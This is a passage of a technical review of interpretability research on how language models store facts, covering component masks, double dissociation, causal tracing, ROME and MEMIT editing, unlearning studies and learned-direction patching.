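Elhelo and colleagues train a mask for every fact in every format. The mask marks each attention head and MLP neuron as selected or not. Training adjusts it over 2,500 steps to satisfy three criteria while selecting as few components as possible.

The selected components are necessary if the model fails without them. The researchers set the components' activations to zero, and training lowers the ablated model's probability of the right answer to chance, which is 0 for an open question and 0.25 for a choice of four. When the question lists possible answers, training also raises the probability of the wrong options, so that the ablated model still handles the format but chooses a wrong answer.

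The components are sufficient if restoring their activations brings the answer back. The researchers replace the subject of the question, such as "France", with placeholder letters, so that the prompt no longer identifies the fact. They then copy in the selected components' activations from the normal run. The score is the fraction restored, calculated from accuracy instead of the logit difference.

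Finally, the components are specific if neither intervention affects anything else. Training penalises any change to the same fact in other formats and to other facts in the same format.

The researchers train the masks for a fact one after another, and each mask cannot select components that an earlier one has taken. They test each mask on two wordings not used in training and measure how much it damages other facts that were also held out from training.

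The official-language dataset for OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, contains 22 countries. Ablating a mask's components lowered accuracy on its own fact and format by 29% to 89% of the normal value, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoration recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholders.

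Results were similar on the other datasets and in the models OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-2-9B. Elhelo and colleagues tested Gemma-2-27B on two datasets with 21 facts each. The drops ranged from 10% to 93%, and the side effects of ablation stayed within 2%. Restoration was less selective in this model. In the official-language dataset, restoring the components for the fill-in-the-blank format also recovered 45% of the accuracy on open questions. All these figures concern well-known facts, because the researchers kept only those that a model answered reliably in every format.

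The masks separate some formats better than others. Elhelo and colleagues score each mask by averaging three quantities: the share of above-chance accuracy that survives on the target, the change on other facts, and the change on other formats. A perfect mask scores 0. Across three models and five datasets, the average was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer and 0.21 for those in which it judges or chooses. The higher score could reflect less complete removal of the target rather than more side effects. A mask with no side effects would score 0.21 if 63% of the above-chance accuracy survived, which could happen if the model relied on components that the mask could not select without damaging something else.

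### Facts that appear in one format first

The researchers also followed facts through the training of a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, using 105 saved versions. If every format draws on one store, they reasoned, a fact should be available in a format as soon as the model can retrieve it in some other format and can handle the new one. With E for the first version in which something works,

E(fact, format) ≤ max(E(fact, any other format), E(format))

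They counted a fact as retrieved when the probability of the right answer, corrected for chance, averaged more than 0.6 across the fact's wordings. They counted a format as learned when the model retrieved at least a quarter of the facts in it. Of the 1,031 fact-format pairs that could test the prediction, 47.9% failed to emerge on time. The figure for OLMo-3.1-32B was 50.3%. With other probability thresholds, the figure ranged from 33.5% to 50.9% across the two models.

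This is evidence against a simple store, in which a fact is either present or absent and a question format works for every fact once it works for a quarter of them. It is weaker evidence against shared storage in general, because a single store could at first hold a fact just strongly enough for the model to recognise the answer in a list but not to produce it.

The order of learning fits this possibility. For each pair of formats, Elhelo and colleagues measured how often a fact that the model could retrieve in the first format appeared on time in the second. When the first format required the model to produce the answer, the rate was 40% to 90%, depending on the pair. When the first format only required it to judge or choose, the rate was 3% to 42%, even though some of these facts may already have been retrievable in a third format. (Both ranges exclude pairs with true-or-false statements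 as the second format. Rates for those pairs were higher, perhaps because the model learned that format very late.) Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer requires less knowledge than producing one.

They also tested whether the log-probability of the right answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format. It is not, and the interaction between fact and format accounts for 23% of the variance in the final model. Differences in how well the model knows each fact could also cause this. A well-known fact may have a log-probability near 0 in every format, while a weaker one has, say, −0.2 in multiple choice and −2 in an open question. The gap between the formats would then depend on the fact, even if the model retrieves it from the same store for both.

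### Double dissociation

Each mask damages its own format and spares the others, which resembles what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation. Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955, and *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains it with Teuber's example of sight and touch. If damage to one part of the brain impairs a patient's ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch, the two abilities may still depend on the same area, because sight may be easier to disturb. But if damage elsewhere impairs touch and spares sight, greater fragility cannot explain both cases, and the natural conclusion is that the two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

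The same reasoning applies to the masks. Another mask damages multiple choice and spares open questions, so being easier can't be the only reason multiple choice survives the ablation of the open-question components. Neuropsychologists who combine evidence from two patients have to assume that the patients' minds were organised alike before the injury. Elhelo and colleagues don't need that assumption, because they ablate the same model each time. Neuropsychologists also assume that undamaged parts carry on as before, but self-repair makes this doubtful for language models.

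Davies argues that separate modules may be the best explanation of a double dissociation, but not the only possible one. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in a network that had no separable components. *Commentary on Thomas* describes how this happens. The network had feed-forward connections and recurrent ones, which loop back. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and relied less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the recurrent connections therefore harmed concrete words more, and damage to the feed-forward connections harmed abstract words more.

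Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, obtained apparent double dissociations by damaging a network with a single route and a single mechanism. The effects of damage varied, and they argue that the striking cases were the two tails of a bell curve. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* argues, from a study of a systematically damaged electrical system, that even when a system does have modules, double dissociations typically do not reveal them.

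Selection is an even greater concern with the masks, because training searches for the components whose removal has the most specific effect. The effect repeats on new wordings, so it is not due to chance variation in the prompts. But it could still be an extreme case, and removing most other sets of components from the same model may not affect one format more than another.

### One store with several readout routes

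A model could also store each fact once and reach it through a different pathway, or readout route, in each format. Elhelo and colleagues reject this explanation. They argue that ablating a readout route should damage every fact in that format and that ablating the stored fact should damage it in every format, but their masks have neither effect.

This rules out a mask that has removed the whole store or a route that handles all facts alike. The mask could still have removed part of a route in which each part carries a particular answer. Suppose one unit, s, supplies "Paris" whenever the prompt asks for the capital of France. Two other units read s and pass "Paris" to the output, q in open questions and m in multiple choice. A similar set of units handles Japan and Tokyo.

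Ablating q stops the network from answering "Paris" to open questions, but it doesn't affect multiple-choice questions or the answer "Tokyo". When placeholders replace "France", s is inactive, but restoring q brings the answer back. So q is necessary, sufficient and specific for open questions, as m is for multiple choice. The two masks don't overlap, yet the network stores the capital of France only once, in s.

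Training would not select s for either mask, because ablating it would hurt performance in both formats and incur the specificity penalty. The search would therefore miss a shared store if the model had one. Restoration cannot show whether one exists either, because q's saved activation comes from a run in which s worked normally.

Elhelo and colleagues also retrained the masks without the rule against shared components. Two masks for the same fact still shared, on average, only 5% of their combined neurons and 0.6% of their heads. The rule therefore did not create the separation, but the specificity penalty still applied and could have created it. The 5% is about twelve times the overlap between random selections of neurons from the same layers, so the masks may share a small core.

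Elhelo and colleagues reply that a readout route tied to one fact already encodes which fact it serves, so the distinction does not affect their conclusion. But q only has to carry the answer, not the association between France and Paris that a database would store. The difference matters for deleting a fact. If there is one store, removing s deletes the fact from every format, whereas separate stores require separate deletions.

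Facts with the same answer could help distinguish the two accounts. If a mask for one Spanish-speaking country also damaged the answers for other Spanish-speaking countries in the same format, its components would probably carry "Spanish" rather than the fact about that country. Elhelo and colleagues report averages over other facts, which could hide such damage. This test cannot be run on the capitals dataset, because no two countries in it share a capital.

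A more direct test would reverse part of the specificity penalty and reward masks that remove a fact from every format while sparing other facts. Small masks that did this would be candidates for a shared store. The search also needs a control, much as probes need to be tested on random labels. A researcher could split the wordings of one format into two arbitrary groups and train a mask to remove the fact for only one group. If this worked as well as separating two formats, the separation between formats would reflect the power of the search more than the organisation of the model.

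In their last experiment, Elhelo and colleagues let the model reason in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought). For the landmark dataset on Gemma-2-9B, ablating the components for a format lowered accuracy in that format by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. They also ablated, for each fact, the components of whichever other format did the most damage. This lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% with reasoning. They conclude that reasoning draws on what the model has stored for several formats.

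A single store could explain the recovery just as well, because the model might still write "Paris" in its reasoning through another route after q is removed, and then copy it into the answer. The masks were also trained to damage direct answers in one format and spare direct answers in the others, but not to do either for written reasoning. This complicates both comparisons, since we should expect less damage to the target and larger side effects when the model reasons, whichever account is right.

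### Conditional collapse

Khemais shows how an ablation can make a network fail in one format without removing the information it needs. The network in the theory must treat two formats differently, and its score is positive when it treats a prompt as format A and negative when it treats it as format B. Khemais proves that deleting a set of components moves the scores of two matching prompts to their original average if and only if the deleted contributions to the two prompts cancel each other out and everything left in the network contributes equally to both prompts.

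For example, suppose a prompt in format A scores +3 and one in format B scores −1, and the deleted components contribute +2 and −2 to those scores. After the deletion, both prompts score +1. The network then treats both as format A, so it answers the format B prompt wrongly in a predictable way. Khemais calls this conditional collapse.

Khemais tested the theory on small transformers. Each prompt lists three key-value pairs, and the network has to give the value of one key. The prompt shows the key itself in format A, and a substitute that the network has to translate back in format B. The ablations are "low-rank", meaning they remove only a few directions from a component's output.

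In one network, Khemais removed a single direction from one attention head. The network then gave the predicted wrong answer on 93% of prompts in format A but still answered 96% of those in format B correctly. When Khemais also removed directions from the MLP in the same layer, the network gave the predicted wrong answer on 98% of prompts in format B and answered 99.7% of those in format A correctly. This is a double dissociation between formats, although the second ablation includes the first. Each key-value pair appears only once, in the prompt, so the result shows that double dissociation does not always imply separate stores. It does not reproduce Elhelo and colleagues' results, because these ablations affected a whole format rather than a single fact.

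The idealised theory does not predict the reversal, because any two sets of components that meet its conditions must produce the same collapse. Khemais's measurements show that the larger ablation violated the first condition. A version of the theorem that allows small violations guaranteed a collapse in only 10% of the cases tested, though both prompts were on the predicted side in 44.5% of them.

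The theory also explains why patching can overstate a component's role and ablation can understate it. In the earlier example, patching either of two components flipped the answer but deleting either did not, because patching reversed the component's contribution to the score, while deletion only removed it. Conversely, if a component contributes the same large amount on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but ablating it can change the answer.

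Khemais found such a disagreement in another of the small networks. Copying the output of the first MLP layer from one format into the other moved the score 104% of the way to its value in the other run and changed the answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the same layer's output weights left 57% of answers in the receiving format correct. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments might conclude that the layer determines the format (from patching) or that it is largely dispensable (from ablation).

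Elhelo and colleagues' official-language results show a similar gap. Restoration recovered at least 69% of the lost accuracy in every format they could test, while ablation removed as little as 29%. Redundant components could explain the gap, but so could the specificity penalty, which limits how much of the target behaviour a mask can remove.

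## Restoring a fact after corrupting the prompt, and where edits work

Elhelo and colleagues corrupted their questions by replacing the subject with placeholder letters. In causal tracing, researchers add random noise to the subject instead. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the layers where a GPT model stores facts. They then developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to test whether changing the weights in those layers would change the facts. Later research found that the tracing result for a fact hardly predicts where an edit of that fact will succeed, although the two experiments had seemed to agree.

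### Causal tracing on one prompt

Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL should continue with "Seattle". Researchers trace this fact with the usual three runs of a restoration experiment. They corrupt the prompt by adding noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", before the first layer processes them. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model loses much of the information about which landmark the prompt mentions. They then restore the residual stream's vector at one token and one layer while the subject stays noisy. Repeating this for every token and layer shows where restoring a single vector brings "Seattle" back.

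Meng and colleagues score the runs by the probability of the right answer instead of the logit difference. They call the drop caused by the noise the total effect, and they measure each restoration by how much it raises the probability again. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) report that on a similar prompt about the Space Needle, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

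GPT-2 XL has 48 layers. Over 1,000 facts that it completes correctly, noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%, and Meng and colleagues give the total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The gains from restoration were largest at two sites:

| What the researchers restored | Token | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The residual stream at layer 15 | Last token of the subject | 8.7 points |
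| Ten MLP layers around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 points |
| Ten attention layers | Last token of the subject | 1.6 points |
| Ten attention layers around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | About 8 points |

The late site, at the end of the prompt, was expected because the model's answer is computed from that position. The early site was a new finding. Restoring one vector at the early site recovered almost half of the total effect, though a lower figure in an appendix to the paper works out to about a third. Restoring a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so the table shows groups of ten layers.

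The researchers also restored vectors at the last subject token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead made no such difference. This suggests that the information restored in early layers reaches the answer through the middle MLP layers.

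Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLP layers recognise the subject at its last token and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers then copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

Some prompts don't follow the average pattern. For one about the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the subject rather than the last. As with any restoration, a large effect shows that the information passes through a place, but it doesn't show that the model stores it there.

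### Noise, metric and window

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the map depends on the details of the method. Using 145 pairs of prompts, they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", and compared the results with those from adding noise. Restoring five neighbouring MLP layers of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak did not stand out with replaced subjects. Depending on the number of layers restored, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

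Part of this difference may be legitimate. The Colosseum is also a famous European landmark, so replacing the subject with it keeps that shared information, while noise can destroy it. But Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the fact, because the model never saw such inputs in training.

Their evidence comes from the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. On normal prompts, the name mover heads direct an average of 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, "Mary". When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads behaved as before, but with the roles of the names reversed. When they added noise to the second "John", the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the lost logit difference after the noise, compared with 1.04 after the name change.

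Meng and colleagues had varied the noise and found similar maps, as long as it was strong enough to do measurable damage, but these checks could not reveal a problem common to all noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, replacing tokens gave a sharper peak than adding noise, so noise does not always exaggerate the peak.

The choice of metric affects which token appears to matter. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects of restoring MLP layers at the last subject token and divided the sum by the corresponding sum for the middle tokens of the subject:

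| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When noise is used to corrupt the prompt and the logit difference to measure the effect, the last subject token therefore matters less than the tokens before it. Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely. If corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to 3%, restoring such a component can lower it by at most 3 percentage points.

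Restoring several layers together also makes the peak higher. For groups of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. The layers may complete a computation that none can complete alone, as in an AND gate, or the restored group may keep corrupted information from passing through. In both cases the effect belongs to the whole group, so we cannot assign it to the middle layer.

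### How ROME and MEMIT change the weights

ROME edits one MLP layer, which has two weight matrices. The first turns the residual stream into neuron activations, and the second, W, turns those activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory that pairs keys with values, where the key k is the vector of neuron activations and the value is the output Wk.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key for the subject by averaging the neuron activations at the last subject token over about 50 texts that put different random words before "Space Needle". It then searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

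The last step is to find a new matrix Ŵ that returns v for k and disturbs other associations as little as possible. Let K hold the old keys as columns and V the old values. The problem is to

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk = v

If W was already the best fit to the old pairs, it satisfies WKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The constraint adds one term to the equation for the new matrix, ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is a vector still to be determined. Subtracting the two equations and writing C for KKᵀ gives

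Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k confirms that the layer now returns the new value:

Ŵk = Wk + Λ × (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = Wk + (v − Wk) = v

The change has rank one, so it can only add a multiple of the vector Λ to the output. C measures how strongly ordinary text activates each combination of neurons, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia.

An invented example with two neurons shows what C does. Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which means ordinary keys use the first neuron more. If k is (1, 1), then C⁻¹k is (¼, 1), and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk is 1¼. Another key k′ receives the share (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ ÷ 1¼ of the change. This share is 20% for the key (1, 0) and 80% for (0, 1), so the edit relies mostly on the neuron that other text uses less.

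This algebra works in any layer where C has an inverse, whether or not W ever held the old fact. The search for v optimizes only for producing the new answer, so v may lie along a direction that is inactive in normal runs. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact in that layer, unless edits elsewhere fail.

Meng and colleagues compared edits at different layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and they carried over to paraphrases best around layer 18, close to the peak in the average tracing results. The researchers took this as confirmation that the middle MLP layers store the facts.

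MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed from ROME, edits thousands of facts at once. Let K₁ hold the new keys and R the changes in output that they require. MEMIT adds to W the matrix

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly the edit protects old associations. For a single fact, this rule makes only the fraction q ÷ (1 + q) of the required change in the layer's output, where q = kᵀC₀⁻¹k. ROME changes the matrix in the same direction, but by just enough to make the whole required change.

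MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, which the researchers chose by causal tracing. They first find a vector z that would produce the new answer if it replaced the residual stream h at the last subject token in layer 8. Then they edit the layers in order, asking layer l for the change

r = (z − h) ÷ (8 − l + 1)

Layer 3 should supply a sixth of the gap, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies all that is left. If every layer delivered its full share, each would contribute one-sixth of the total. The researchers recompute the activations after each edit, because a change in one layer affects the next. ROME edits only one layer and changes it much more. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) measured a 35-fold amplification in that layer in GPT-2 XL.

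### Does the trace of a fact predict where to edit it?

Hase and colleagues noticed that for many facts, the tracing effect in GPT-J peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. Yet the edits worked for these facts too. They therefore compared tracing and editing fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they ran ROME separately in nine of the model's 28 layers and measured

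rewrite score = (P after the edit − P before the edit) ÷ (1 − P before the edit)

where P is the probability of the new, false answer. The tracing effect for a layer was the fraction restored by a group of five MLP layers centred on it, at whichever token gave the largest effect.

Facts with a stronger tracing effect at layer 6 were not easier to edit there, as they should have been if editing worked best where the model stores a fact. The correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then combined all the layers and used regression to predict the rewrite score. The choice of edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score (R² = 0.947) and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing effect added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer ROME edited already explained.

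Tracing might suit some other kind of edit better, so they tried five editing problems with four methods: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning (ordinary further training) of one layer, and fine-tuning of five layers. Of the five problems, fact forcing is the most similar to causal tracing, because the model receives a noisy subject and has to give the right answer.

| Problem | Goal of the edit | R² from the edit layer alone | Largest gain from adding tracing |
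|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Give a new, false answer | 0.677–0.947 | 0.002 |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noisy prompt produced | 0.067–0.751 | 0.015 |
| Fact erasure | Make the right answer less likely | 0.643–0.925 | 0.003 |
| Fact amplification | Make the right answer more likely | 0.383–0.905 | 0.011 |
| Fact forcing | Give the right answer despite a noisy subject | 0.345–0.697 | 0.032 |

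Tracing helped most with fact forcing, where it added 0.027 for fine-tuning one layer and 0.032 for fine-tuning five, but only 0.003 for ROME and 0.009 for MEMIT. The advantage probably comes from the noisy subject, since changing the target answer or lowering a probability instead of raising it made little difference. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues conclude that ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer is better.

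### Scores near the ceiling

The R² of 0.947 is high mainly because the edit layer identifies the edits in layer 28, where ROME mostly failed. ROME's rewrite score averaged 99% at layer 6 and more than 96% at every tested layer except layer 28, the last. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the scores had an overall standard deviation of about 0.32, close to the 0.31 that would result if eight layers always scored 1 and one always scored 0. The scores at the other eight layers therefore varied little, which left little for tracing or anything else to explain. This lack of variation also makes the correlation at layer 6 less informative, because most of the scores there must have been close to 1.

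Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other measures, for which the edit layer left more variation unexplained. One was a paraphrase score, which measures whether the new answer appears when the question is worded differently. For ROME, the edit layer explained 27.9% of the variation in this score, and adding tracing raised the figure to 30.3%. For the neighbourhood score, which measures whether similar subjects keep their answers, the figures were 1.1% and 1.5%. For tracing reversal with ROME, they were 29.4% and 31.0%. In all three cases, most of the variation remained unexplained, so a useful predictor could have raised the figure further.

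R² does not show the direction of a relationship, so even these small gains do not mean that a stronger tracing effect leads to a better edit. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the average tended to be slightly lower where the tracing effect was higher. The ceiling on rewrite scores weakens the original result, but these measures support the same conclusion.

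The result also holds for facts whose tracing effects are concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues picked out 74 such facts, and tracing still added only 0.002 to the R² for ROME. They reached the same conclusion with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a form of zero ablation in place of causal tracing.

A possible objection is that the trace is too imprecise to predict where edits work. A predictor with a lot of measurement error will correlate weakly with everything, and Zhang and Nanda's results suggest that corrupting the subject with noise and restoring layers in groups make causal tracing imprecise. Zero ablation does not settle this, since it also gives the model abnormal activations. A better test would replace the subject with a different one and restore one layer at a time.

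The two teams' results are also more compatible than they first appear. Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts and found that tracing effects and editing success were both highest in the middle layers. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact is a better guide to where to edit it than that average. They accept that causal tracing helped to identify the last subject token as a good place to edit, although they did not test this choice fact by fact.

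### Many layers could store a fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits succeed where the trace is weak because many layers could store a fact, and only some happen to. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a strong enough addition from one layer can override what five or ten earlier or later layers contribute. In the toy network, the edit likewise added a competing pathway and left the old copies of the information intact.

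This is close to Meng and colleagues' own conjecture that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact. If that is right, successful edits to the middle layers cannot show which of those layers originally held the fact.

Hase and colleagues find their hypothesis surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. They cite a 2021 study of the language model BERT as showing that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues cite the same study as showing that swapping layers changes the model's behaviour very little. Both claims could be true if only neighbouring layers are interchangeable, but neither team tests this.

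Tracing shows where the model carries the information in a normal run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Researchers have often edited a component to confirm that they had located a behaviour correctly. On this evidence, a successful edit does little to confirm the location unless the same edit fails on other components.

### Locating a mechanism

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that the problem is causal tracing, not localisation in general. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, so it may favour those that extract a fact and turn it into output text. Editing those components could leave the fact in earlier layers, where the model could still draw on it when asked a different kind of question. They therefore searched for the MLP layers that look up a fact and add it to the residual stream.

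One of Guo and colleagues' datasets lists 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and selected the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find the components that write the answer into the output, and then the MLP layers that supply those components.

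They fine-tuned Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B to give new answers, changing only the layers selected by lookup. For comparison, they also fine-tuned components selected by causal tracing, components selected at random, and the whole model. The traced and random components each had as many parameters as the layers selected by lookup.

When Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, beating the other localised edits by more than 40% in accuracy on the new answer. They also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

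The probe results were consistent with this. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes on early layers could still recover the original sport with almost 100% accuracy. After edits to the lookup layers, probes recovered the new sport earlier and more consistently. This is partly expected, because Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining results are more independent of that choice.

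The size of the advantage varied with the facts edited and the test used. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player at once, most selections performed about equally well. On the varied facts, edits to the lookup layers did best on multiple-choice questions and paraphrases. Retraining recovered almost nothing after any of the edits, so it could not distinguish the methods.

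These results agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, which often did no better here than fine-tuning the whole model. Their rewrite score, when near 1, shows that the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt, while Guo and colleagues measure whether the old answer returns in another format or after retraining. Guo and colleagues also use the same lookup layers for every athlete, so their results show that choosing the right part of the model helps, but not that locating each fact separately is useful.

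Some of the benefit might come from the depth of the layers. Guo and colleagues also trained randomly selected MLP components, which controls for component type but not position. A stricter control would be to train a block of neighbouring MLP layers at the same depth, chosen without probes or patching.

### Newer tests of localisation

Other studies suggest that a rough location is enough. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Model with Knowledge Neuronal Ensemble* (2024) located parameters using only a quarter of the facts to be edited. Edits succeeded about as often as when the method used all the facts, and they did less damage to unrelated knowledge.

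The clearest benefit of a narrower edit seems to be fewer side effects. *CoME* (2025) describes an editing method that also removes the outdated fact, changing only the parameters most associated with it. Without this restriction, the model gave the new answers almost as reliably, but the edits disrupted unrelated facts more. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that editing methods guided by causal tracing often disturb similar but unrelated facts, and that selecting individual neurons gives better results.

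It is less clear whether this extends beyond facts. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that most editing research uses facts because they are easy to define and score. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) found no such advantage over randomly chosen components in a broader test of further training. It suggests that training moves attention-based skills to other components, so locations found beforehand become outdated, while knowledge in MLP layers tends to stay in place.

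All these studies lack an independent record of where the model stores a fact. If a researcher scores one localisation method against a location found by another, the score shows only whether the two methods agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoid this by choosing where the model will store the facts before it learns them.

They selected 1,200 fictional people from a synthetic dataset of personal details, such as phone numbers and birth cities, and divided them into six groups. They then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights. Training on text about a group could change only that group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. The task was to make each model forget the people in three groups and remember those in the other three.

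Existing unlearning methods suppressed the answers well, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could recover the information. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient-based method the true locations of the information, it erased the information thoroughly, and attacks were less able to recover it. This is the strongest evidence that knowing the accurate location can help, because the result doesn't depend on any method for finding that location.

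The design also makes the task easier than it would be in an ordinary model, because it puts the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights. A researcher who knows the locations can therefore erase one set with little risk to the other. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this separation. If two facts share weights, a researcher who knows exactly where the model stores them still might not be able to remove one and leave the other intact.

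## Patching a single learned direction

So far, researchers have mostly patched or edited whole components, such as attention heads or MLP layers. A component can carry several pieces of information at once, and many researchers think that a model represents each of them as a direction in activation space. They therefore try to patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. They rarely know the right direction in advance, so they train one until patching it changes the answer. But training can find a direction that the model does not normally use and that still changes the answer when patched.

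### How researchers learn a direction

Let v be a vector of length 1. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt and a base prompt, and replaces only the part of the base activation that lies along v:

patched activation = base activation + (s − b)v

Here s and b are the projections of the source and base activations onto v, or how far each activation extends along v. Everything at right angles to v keeps its base value.

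Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds v by gradient descent. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used it on the task with Mary and John to look for the signal in GPT-2 small that indicates whether the repeated name comes first or second. Training adjusted v so that the patched model scored the right name higher when the source and base sentences had the names in the same order, and the wrong name higher when the order differed. The model's weights stayed fixed, and the researchers tested v on names and sentence templates not used in training.

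The theory of causal abstraction gives a reason to treat success as evidence that v carries a variable. The researcher writes down a simple causal model of the task. For the names, it could have one variable that records whether the repeated name comes first, and an output that picks the other name. The researcher then makes the same swap in both models, by setting the variable to its value from the source sentence in the simple model and patching along v in the network. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of sentence pairs on which the two outputs agree. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that at 100%, the simple model faithfully explains how the network behaves under the interventions tested. The explanation may not hold for normal runs, because a patch can create activations that no prompt would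 produce.

### A direction made of two unused units

Makelov and colleagues show this with a small network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units and no threshold:

| Unit | Value | Weight in the output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | x | 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 2 |
| h3 | x | 1 |

Unit h1 is disconnected because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit h2 is dormant because it is 0 for every input, although changing it could change the output. Only h3 carries x to the output.

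Let the base input be −1, with hidden values (−1, 0, −1), and the source input be +1, with hidden values (1, 0, 1). We patch along the sum of h1 and h2, which is the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The base and source projections onto v are −1/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds √2 × v = (1, 1, 0) to the base hidden values. They become (0, 1, −1), and the output is 2 × 1 − 1 = +1.

The output flips from −1 to +1, as it would if the researcher had copied h3. The difference in h1 determines how far the patch moves the hidden values along v, and because v also includes h2, the patch moves h2 from 0 to 1. No input produces the resulting hidden values. If the researcher copied h1 and h2 in full, the hidden values would be (1, 0, −1) and the output would stay at −1.

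### The MLP between the position signal and the name movers

In the indirect-object circuit, the MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the name movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues found that this MLP contributed little to the task. The signal can bypass it through the residual stream, much as x reaches the output through h3. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space are disconnected from its output.

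Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in these neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last word. They also split each direction into a part that later components read and a part that they ignore. Later components together read the whole residual stream, so for that direction the researchers counted only what the three name movers read. They measured

decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch ÷ normal logit difference)

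At 100%, the two names score equally on average. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher. A negative value means the patch increased the right name's lead.

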